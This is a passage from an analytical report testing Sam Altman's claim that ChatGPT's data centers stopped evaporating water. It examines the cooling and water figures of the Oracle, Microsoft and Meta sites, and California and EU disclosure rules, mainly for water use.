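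At a site with 100 megawatts of AI servers, the air-cooled fifth would be 20 megawatts. If towers cooled only that part, at 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 210 million liters of water a year, even if the rest of the site used none. Spraying water only in hot weather, at 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, would use about 26 million. Air-cooled chillers would evaporate no water but would use more electricity on hot days. Most data centers also contain ordinary servers, storage and networking equipment cooled entirely by air, so the air-cooled share of a whole campus can be well above a fifth.

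## Whether ChatGPT's data centers have stopped evaporating water

Altman said in New Delhi that "we" used to use evaporative cooling but no longer do. That is close to true of the new data centers that other companies are building for OpenAI. It is very unlikely to be true of all the data centers that run ChatGPT, and it is false for the industry as a whole.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier for years, and *Stargate Community* (2026), OpenAI's January statement about the new sites, still calls it one of the company's "key providers". Oracle supplies most of the new sites. OpenAI has also signed contracts with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and with the cloud divisions of Google and Amazon. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of ChatGPT each supplier runs, so testing Altman's claim requires checking how each one cools its buildings.

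### The new sites

Most of the new sites belong to Stargate, a program OpenAI announced in January 2025 to secure 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. It passed that goal within about 15 months, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), but much of the capacity existed only in contracts and plans. In January 2026, a month before Altman's remark, OpenAI described only the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, as running.

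OpenAI says that all its Stargate campuses use "closed-loop or low-water" designs. It names five campuses with Oracle (two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin) and one with Microsoft, also in Wisconsin. Campuses that fit this description could still evaporate water, because a closed loop can pass its heat to equipment that evaporates water, and "low-water" allows some evaporation. Oracle is more specific. Grizzel calls the cooling at the AI data centers Oracle is building in those four states "non-evaporative", and Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told the Associated Press in September 2025 that the company had designed its Stargate sites "to not use water", as Cheddar reported.

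Four of the six campuses have published water figures that can be compared.

| Site | Company | Cooling | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Sealed loop, no evaporation | 8 to 11 million gallons to fill; 0.1 to 0.4 million gallons a year expected afterwards |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Sealed loop, no evaporation | About 20,000 gallons a day expected for offices, with a limit of 60,000 |
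| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, with Vantage | Sealed loop, no evaporation | Up to 1.2 million gallons a day, which Vantage says is for fighting fires |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Sealed loop for AI servers, evaporation in hot weather for other servers | About 23,000 gallons on an average day and up to 700,000 on the peak day |

Fortune, citing the Texas Tribune, reported that Abilene's first fill took 8 million gallons, while the Associated Press reported 1 million. The smaller figure is probably for just one of the site's eight buildings, which would make the two reports consistent. OpenAI puts the fill at roughly two Olympic swimming pools per building, which is about 1.3 million gallons, or between 10 and 11 million for all eight.

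Estimates of what the site will use after that differ more. The Associated Press reported that Oracle expected each building to need another 12,000 gallons a year, or 96,000 gallons for the site. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that the finished site's cooling system would use about as much water as four average households, which is roughly 430,000 gallons a year. Neither company has explained the difference, but even the higher figure is small. Cooling towers serving 100 megawatts of computing equipment would evaporate that much in about 14 hours.

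OpenAI also cites Abilene's mayor, Weldon Hurt, who said the site will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Half a day's use in a city of about 130,000 people would be several million gallons, at least ten times what four households use in a year. Hurt may have been counting the first fill.

All these annual-use figures are forecasts. Neither company appears to have published a meter reading, although the Abilene site was already training and serving AI models in January 2026, and OpenAI later trained GPT-5.5 there. The water comes from the city's system, so a metered figure should exist. Residents have reason to want it, because when the Associated Press visited in September 2025, the city's reservoirs were about half full and people could water their lawns only two days a week.

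Oracle calls the New Mexico site Project Jupiter. In *Project Jupiter Water Facts*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, writes that the cooling system will use no public drinking water and that day-to-day cooling will need no added water. Oracle is buying undrinkable well water from someone who already holds the rights to it. Pitcock doesn't say how much of this water the cooling system needs for its first fill or later top-offs.

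Offices at the site, including kitchens and restrooms, should use about 20,000 gallons of drinking water a day, or 7.3 million gallons a year. That is slightly more than the average large office building in Virginia's audit, so Altman's September comparison of a very large modern data center with an office fits Oracle's plans for this site. The 7.3 million gallons is also about 17 times what OpenAI expects Abilene's whole cooling system to use, so at sites like these the toilets and kitchens would use much more water than the cooling.

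Project Jupiter may also use very little water indirectly. Oracle plans to power it entirely with on-site fuel cells, which generate electricity without burning fuel or boiling water for steam. According to Pitcock, they need 960,000 gallons of water to start up and none in normal operation. If they work as planned, a query's direct and indirect water use would both be close to zero, apart from any water used to produce the fuel.

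Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant is the clearest exception. OpenAI lists it among the sites with closed-loop or low-water designs, but as Han and colleagues point out, its non-AI servers will need evaporative cooling in hot weather. A chatbot also needs non-AI servers, for example to store conversations, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it will use the ones at Mount Pleasant.

OpenAI has been more careful in writing than Altman was on stage. Its April post says that Abilene doesn't use "traditional evaporative cooling towers", a narrower claim than that no water evaporates there. In an August letter to Texas governor Greg Abbott, OpenAI (2026) promised to "minimize water consumption" and to "prioritize" efficient cooling, including closed loops. If OpenAI had given up evaporative cooling everywhere, it could have promised more.

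Altman's "we don't do that" probably describes the design of Oracle's planned sites accurately. Oracle has said so repeatedly and specifically, and evaporation on this scale would be hard to hide from the utility supplying the water. The claim is weaker for Mount Pleasant, and at most of the other campuses the buildings were not yet running when Altman made it.

### Microsoft's data centers

In 2024 Microsoft introduced a data center design that evaporates no water because it combines a sealed loop at the chips with air-cooled chillers. The company expects the design to save more than 125 million liters (33 million gallons) of water a year at each data center, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). But Gizmodo pointed out in 2025 that ChatGPT ran in Microsoft's data centers and that the company wouldn't pilot the closed-loop ones for at least another year.

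Most of Microsoft's existing data centers use older methods. The company says about 90 percent of the data centers it owned in 2025 had "low- to zero-water" cooling and calls the other 10 percent legacy sites. The main design since 2008 has been direct air cooling, which evaporates water only on hot days. *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, by Priest and Solomon, gives the annual water use of a data center with each kind of cooling.

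| Cooling | When it evaporates water | Million liters a year per data center |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | All year | 750 to 1,150 |
| Hybrid fluid coolers | In hot summer weather | 350 to 425 |
| Direct air | Above 85°F | 0 to 300 |
| Air-cooled chillers | Never | 0 |
| Sealed loop for AI chips | Never | 0 |

The 90 percent figure therefore includes many buildings that still evaporate water. A data center with direct air cooling can use up to 300 million liters (79 million gallons) a year, as much as 12 of Virginia's large offices. Microsoft doesn't say what share of its data centers evaporate no water.

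Microsoft's owned data centers had an average WUE of 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour in the financial year that ended in June 2025, down 25 percent since 2022 and nearly 90 percent since its first data centers in the early 2000s. Altman's June 2025 numbers imply 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour, which this average makes harder to explain, unless ChatGPT ran at sites that used much more water per kilowatt-hour than Microsoft's average.

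Water use does vary enough between Microsoft's sites for that to be possible. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives electricity and water figures for each location where the company owns data centers. The ratios below are water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of all the electricity a site uses, so they are not quite the same as WUE.

| Location | Electricity, GWh | Water withdrawn, million liters | Liters per kWh |
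|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 339 | 423 | 1.25 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Chicago, Illinois | 369 | 204 | 0.55 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152 | 264 | 0.12 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,114 | 362 | 0.12 |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 |
| All listed locations | 15,931 | 4,717 | 0.30 |

Phoenix and Quincy together account for almost half of the water but only about 15 percent of the electricity. In Phoenix, Microsoft seems to use direct air cooling, which it counts as a low-water design. But Han and colleagues, citing Microsoft's information on Arizona, report that such systems may evaporate water up to 40 percent of the time in hot climates, and Phoenix is hot for much of the year. The Phoenix data centers withdraw about as much water per kilowatt-hour as a typical site with cooling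 towers, even after Microsoft improved their controls and cut their WUE by 23 percent in a year.

Some locations use mostly recycled or other non-potable water. It makes up 99 percent of the total in Singapore, 79 percent in San Antonio and 74 percent in Quincy, while Phoenix has no such source. Using non-potable water reduces the demand on drinking-water plants, but the water still evaporates.

Microsoft's data centers in the Des Moines area, where OpenAI trained GPT-4, use little water per kilowatt-hour over the year, but they still spray water in summer. Han and colleagues found that summer water use made the data center in West Des Moines its utility's largest customer in both 2024 and 2025.

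Microsoft's water consumption rose from 4.0 to 8.2 billion liters (about 2.2 billion gallons) between the financial years 2020 and 2025, including a 22 percent increase in the last year. Its consumption per kilowatt-hour fell by 40 percent, but its electricity use more than tripled, from 10.8 to 37 terawatt-hours. The company also says that it replenished 14.3 billion liters in 2025, more than the 13.3 billion it withdrew, through projects such as restoring wetlands and repairing leaks, but these projects don't change how its data centers shed heat.

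The published WUE also leaves out much of the computing that Microsoft sells. The data centers in the table of locations used 15.9 terawatt-hours, or 43 percent of the company's electricity. Most of the rest presumably went to data centers that Microsoft leases from other companies, since offices use far less.

If Microsoft's totals include its leased data centers, they allow a rough estimate of how much water evaporates there. At 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, the data centers Microsoft owns consumed about 3.7 billion liters, which leaves 4.5 billion for leased data centers and offices. With Han and colleagues' ratios of consumption to withdrawal (75 percent for data centers and 10 percent for offices), the leased data centers consumed about 4 billion liters, slightly more than the owned ones. The estimate could be well off, because Microsoft has to estimate water use at some sites, but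 it suggests that leased data centers account for a large share of the evaporation.

These figures end in June 2025, eight months before Altman spoke, and Microsoft can't have replaced the cooling at dozens of sites in that time. Priest and Solomon still described the older systems in the present tense in June 2026. Microsoft's target for 2030 is a WUE 40 percent below its 2022 level, or about 0.22 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the company expects to still be evaporating water then.

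### Everything that runs ChatGPT

The other suppliers make Altman's claim harder to defend. Amazon uses evaporation at many of its data centers on hot days, and most of Google's American sites use water for cooling. Han and colleagues, citing Google's 2025 environmental report, write that only four of those 23 sites are air-cooled. CoreWeave is harder to check because it rents many of its buildings. Oracle's description of its cooling covers the new AI sites but gives no figures for the older data centers in its cloud business.

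Altman could still be right if OpenAI had moved all of ChatGPT to the new sites. This is somewhat plausible, because one very large campus could easily handle the 35 megawatts that his figures imply for all of ChatGPT's queries in mid-2025, or the roughly 280 megawatts that Ren's revised estimate implies.

But OpenAI has never said that it made such a move, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs data centers in several places, so that it keeps working when one fails and responds quickly on other continents. OpenAI was also using Abilene to train new models. And in January 2026 it called Microsoft a key provider, which it is unlikely to have done if it no longer needed Microsoft's existing data centers.

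Some of the data centers that run ChatGPT almost certainly still evaporate water, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of it is due to ChatGPT. As a rough estimate, if every query used 0.34 watt-hours at Microsoft's average WUE, each would evaporate about 0.09 milliliters on site. For 2.5 billion queries a day, that is about 84 million liters (22 million gallons) a year, or 1 percent of what Microsoft consumes. At Phoenix's rate of withdrawal, the total would be nearly four times as much. It would also be higher if queries used more energy, and lower if some of them ran in Abilene.

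### The rest of the industry

Many data center operators still evaporate water. Of the 12 unnamed companies in Han and colleagues' study, the five that run their own very large data centers had WUEs from 0.10 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and the seven that rent out space had WUEs from 0.06 to 1.28. Even the company with the lowest WUE reported withdrawing water for evaporative cooling.

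The averages also hide differences between a single company's sites. In an appendix, Han and colleagues cite a report by Equinix, one of the largest companies that rent out data center space, of an average of 1.55 liters per kilowatt-hour at its facilities with evaporative cooling. They calculate 1.13 for Google's American data centers and note that leaving out the air-cooled sites would raise the figure. A company can lower its average by opening dry-cooled sites while its older sites evaporate as much water as before.

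Xylem and Global Water Intelligence, a market research company, estimate that 56 percent of data centers use evaporative cooling. Xylem sells water technology, so it gains if data center operators worry about water. The figure is still plausible, partly because it covers any data center that uses evaporation "in some form", whether it sprays its air on a few hot afternoons or runs cooling towers all year.

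That breadth makes 56 percent compatible with Microsoft's claim that 90 percent of its data centers use little or no water, because a data center with direct air cooling belongs in both groups. It also means the 56 percent figure doesn't reliably show how much water the industry evaporates, though it is enough to show that the industry hasn't stopped.

New data centers are moving in the direction Altman described. According to an article in The Information, the largest AI data centers have shifted to closed-loop systems, which recirculate liquid and can cut a data center's freshwater consumption by 50 to 70 percent. Even a 70 percent cut would leave a data center using almost a third as much water as before.

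### A closed loop with 8 million gallons a day

A data center with a closed loop can still evaporate a lot of water. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will have a closed loop, but also an agreement with the city for up to 8 million gallons of water a day. The campus doesn't run ChatGPT, but Meta (2026) describes it in nearly the same terms that OpenAI uses for Stargate.

Han and colleagues discuss the water agreement without naming the data center's owner. The agreement is with a company called Orla, LLC, but they cite Meta's announcement as a description of the same site, and other reports also suggest that the site is Meta's. ENR, a construction trade publication, places Meta's data center in the industrial district that the new water supply will serve. According to WISH-TV's *Meta proposes $800 million data center in Lebanon*, a lawyer told the city council in November 2024 that Meta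 had asked for 3 million gallons a day there, in phases from 2027 to 2031. When construction began in February 2026, the project had grown from $800 million to more than $10 billion.

The agreement allows the site an average of 4 million gallons a day, as well as the peak of 8 million. Taken literally, the average contradicts Meta's description, because a site that used no water for most of the year couldn't average half of its peak. Han and colleagues think the average is a placeholder in case Meta changes the cooling system. Meta's existing American data centers withdraw about 0.20 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site with a full gigawatt of computing equipment would average at most 1.27 million gallons a day, equivalent to drawing 8 million gallons on 58 days a year and none on the rest.

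Eight million gallons a day is almost a third of the 25 million the district is due to receive by 2031, and the campus may not be able to run at full capacity until that supply arrives. Han and colleagues value the water and sewer capacity set aside for the campus at about $270 million, though they caution that Meta won't necessarily pay that amount. Meta says it will cover the full cost of its water and sewer service and spend more than $120 million on water infrastructure, roads, transmission lines and other utility upgrades.

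## What companies disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders know how much water the city of Lebanon has promised Meta because the amount is in the city's agreement with the company. No comparable document covers ChatGPT. To check Altman's figure of a third of a milliliter per query, a researcher would need to know how much electricity each model uses per query, which data centers process the queries, and how much water those data centers use. OpenAI has published one average each for electricity and water, both from mid-2025, and forecasts for the Abilene site.

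OpenAI's suppliers publish more than it does, but not enough to work out how much water ChatGPT uses. Microsoft's figures by location leave out the buildings it leases, and Oracle's figures for its new sites are mostly forecasts. None of the suppliers reports how much of a site's work is for ChatGPT, and they rarely publish figures for peak-day water use. National totals are also incomplete, because the United States may have about 13,000 midsize data centers that companies run for their own use, according to Masanet, and many of those companies may never report anything.

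A town can learn almost nothing about its local data center's water use from a company-wide average, even an accurate one. Suppose a company has ten sites that use equal amounts of electricity. Nine use 0.1 liters of water per kilowatt-hour and the tenth uses 2.0. The company could truthfully report an average of 0.29, close to Microsoft's, and people living near the tenth site couldn't tell that it uses 20 times as much water as each of the others.

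"The information we have is so limited," Ren told Becker, who was checking Altman's claim about almonds. Kiparsky, the Berkeley water specialist, said the public information "seems all over the place" and that California therefore needed the two disclosure bills then awaiting the governor's signature.

### How disclosure became a political question

Seven in ten Americans oppose building a data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly oppose it, according to a May 2026 Gallup poll reported in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The title quotes Altman's remark to Time magazine. Only 8 percent of the opponents live near a data center, so most of them formed their opinion from what they read and hear. Masanet counted about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centers and water in 2021, over 24,000 in 2025, and over 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

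The poll doesn't show that secrecy caused the opposition, since people also worry about electricity bills and noise. But secrecy makes it harder for a developer to address their concerns. Iris Stewart-Frey of Santa Clara University, who led a study of how rarely developers disclose their water use, thinks distrust of the industry contributed to a fight over a data center in Gilroy, California. She told CalMatters, in an article LAist republished as *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year*, that the lack of transparency was "biting them in the back".

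Politicians have responded with a flood of proposals. Masanet cites a count of more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use introduced in the United States since January 2025. (Osmonbekov gives a similar number for something else: by July 2026, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data centers.)

A few state measures are already in force, though they cover data centers in general, not just their water use. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide data center moratorium by executive order for one year, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order that set environmental and other requirements for data centers and removed AI data centers from a fast-track permitting program. A moratorium gives officials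 time to gather information, but it doesn't require existing data centers to provide any.

### California's two laws

Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wrote both bills that Kiparsky was discussing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill of hers in 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements" without understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. He signed both new bills into law on 21 September 2026, in a package of seven on data centers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development*. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed.

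Assembly Bill 2619, which the legislature passed on 27 August, requires data centers to report their water use. GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation, has the final text. Before applying for a first business license or permit, a data center's owner or operator must tell the local water supplier where the water will come from and how much the site expects to use on its peak day, in its peak month and in an average year. The application to the city or county must include the same estimates. At each renewal, the operator must report the previous year's actual use and the type of cooling system. The law covers data centers of every size, and false statements count as perjury.

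Assembly Bill 2469, passed four days later, sets conditions for approving data centers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), a city or county may not permit a new data center, or an expansion that raises peak water use, until the developer has supplied an assessment of the water supply and a projection of the site's water use. From 2028, the developer must also submit a plan for cutting water use in droughts. The developer must pay the full cost of any pipes, treatment or storage that the water supplier says the project needs.

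That last rule makes mandatory what Vantage agreed to do in Port Washington, but it doesn't clearly cover a town that already has spare capacity. A data center could use up the surplus without new construction, and whoever came next would have to pay for the expansion.

The reporting law also has gaps. An operator must estimate its highest daily water use in advance but never has to report the actual figure. The yearly figure covers water withdrawn, delivered or otherwise used on site, so it doesn't show how much evaporated, and it can combine water for cooling with water for toilets and lawns. Yearly reports are also tied to the renewal of a business license or equivalent permit. Some places, including San Diego County, don't issue business licenses, according to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *AB 2619* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, and an equivalent permit that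 never expires would not trigger a yearly report.

Legislators also removed other provisions. In April the reporting bill still required operators to report indirect water use, meaning the water used to generate their electricity, and it defined total water use as direct plus indirect. The final version dropped indirect water use but still requires operators to report "total water use and direct water use", without explaining how the two now differ. Legislators also cut a requirement for state agencies to write guidance for local governments, which would have cost an estimated $2 million in the first year and $1 million a year after that. Earlier versions of the approvals bill would have kept most new data centers out of areas where groundwater is critically depleted, according to CalMatters' *AB 2469* (2026).

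Kiparsky called the bills "necessary, but not sufficient" because small communities will struggle to interpret what they receive. He wants the state to send experts to help them and to publish all the reports in one place. The reporting law requires neither, so researchers may have to collect the figures from one city or county at a time.

### Why operators opposed the bills

The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the coalition's members. The coalition's position isn't necessarily that of every member, but OpenAI was a member while the coalition was opposing water disclosure and Altman was telling a podcast audience that worries about water don't hold "up to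 any scrutiny".

In a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis, opponents argued that detailed water and energy figures could let competitors work out how much computing a data center does. The argument has some merit, because water use at a site that cools by evaporation rises and falls with the heat from the servers. Daily readings might therefore reveal when a company began training a large model. A yearly total reveals much less, and Microsoft already publishes yearly figures by location, so it apparently doesn't think they reveal its secrets.

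In the letter, the opponents also warned that because data centers serve hospitals, banks and police forces, details of the centers' water supply could help criminals or foreign governments. This is a reasonable argument for keeping pipe routes and pump locations confidential, but a less convincing one for withholding a site's annual water use. For the water source, the law requires companies to disclose only the type, such as drinking water or recycled water.

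Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition made a different objection, that the bills single out data centers. She told CalMatters that similar commercial and industrial users should have to report too, since this would give "a holistic view of water demands". She has a point, because poor data on both data centers and factories makes them hard to compare, but this is an argument for more disclosure. Other opponents said that existing state law already gives water agencies the information they need, according to the Water Education Foundation's *California Legislature passes data center water bill*. The Santa Clara Valley Water District, a large agency that supplies an area with many data centers, disagreed. It supported both bills and said the information would help it plan.

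The joint letter cited JLARC's comparison of Virginia's data centers with office buildings, which depended on disclosed utility records. For the national total, it cited Bluefield Research's estimate of 39 billion gallons in 2025, though the companies behind the letter could have added up their own meter readings instead.

As of mid-August, the League of California Cities and two associations of counties opposed the approvals bill because it would bar local governments from approving a project whose developer had not supplied the required information. They considered this an intrusion on local permitting powers.

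### The European Union's rules

The European Union collects more data than California will, but makes less public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators supply 18 figures on energy and sustainability, including total energy use and water input, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). The database uses these figures to calculate four indicators, including PUE and WUE.

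The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each data center's figures confidential, on the grounds that releasing them could harm the operators' commercial interests. The preamble says operators themselves should publish their information, but EU law exempts trade secrets.

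Some operators publish water and energy figures for individual data centers. Verizon (2026) reported a WUE of 0.00 and a PUE of 1.64 for its data center in Saint-Denis, near Paris. The site used practically no water but had a high electricity overhead, which the WUE alone does not show.

About 770 data centers took part in the first round of reporting, roughly 36 percent of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. In the first year, the regulation let operators omit some figures they couldn't measure. Averages from that round therefore describe only the operators that reported, which may well be the ones that manage their water and energy most carefully.

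The Commission has since drafted a label that would grade data centers by name. Its draft annexes (European Commission, 2026) propose seven classes for water, from A for a WUE of 0.1 or less to G for anything above 1.0. Microsoft's average of 0.27 would earn a C, the 0.95 implied by Altman's numbers an F, and Google's 1.15 a G. Stan's *EU tells Big Tech* (2026) reports that a dispute over nuclear power delayed the label in June. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) objects that the published rating scheme still keeps data centers' environmental impact confidential, and urges members of the European Parliament to oppose the scheme before a 9 November deadline.

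In September 2026, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports also challenged the secrecy by filing a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on the public's right to environmental information (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). Lighthouse argues in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that officials already hold the key figures and won't let the public see them. If the complaint leads the EU to release the figures, researchers could compare hundreds of sites without any operator having to measure anything new.

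### Measurements that would settle the disputes

The table lists what outsiders would need to know and what the two sets of rules will provide.

| Disputed point | Useful measurement | California's two laws | EU reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much water a query uses | Electricity per query for each model, and the sites that answer the queries | Not required | Not required |
| Whether ChatGPT's data centers still evaporate water | Water consumed and cooling type at each site that runs ChatGPT | Yearly water use and cooling type by site, without saying whose work it does | Yearly water input by site, confidential |
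| Whether a very large data center uses as little water as an office | Metered yearly use, with cooling separate from kitchens and toilets | Yearly use by site, not necessarily separated | Yearly water input by site, confidential |
| How much water power plants use for a site | The site's electricity use and the local EWIF | Dropped from the reporting bill | Electricity use by site, confidential; no EWIF |
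| Whether a site strains a town's supply | Actual use on the highest day | A projection before the site opens | Yearly figures only |

Both sets of rules apply to whoever owns or operates the data center. When OpenAI rents its computing, its supplier must report but does not have to say how much of the water was used for ChatGPT. Only OpenAI can provide the figures in the table's first row.

The California and EU rules also apply only to data centers within their borders. None of the six Stargate campuses that OpenAI named in January is in either place, so the rules won't make Abilene's water meter readings public, though Oracle and OpenAI could publish them themselves.
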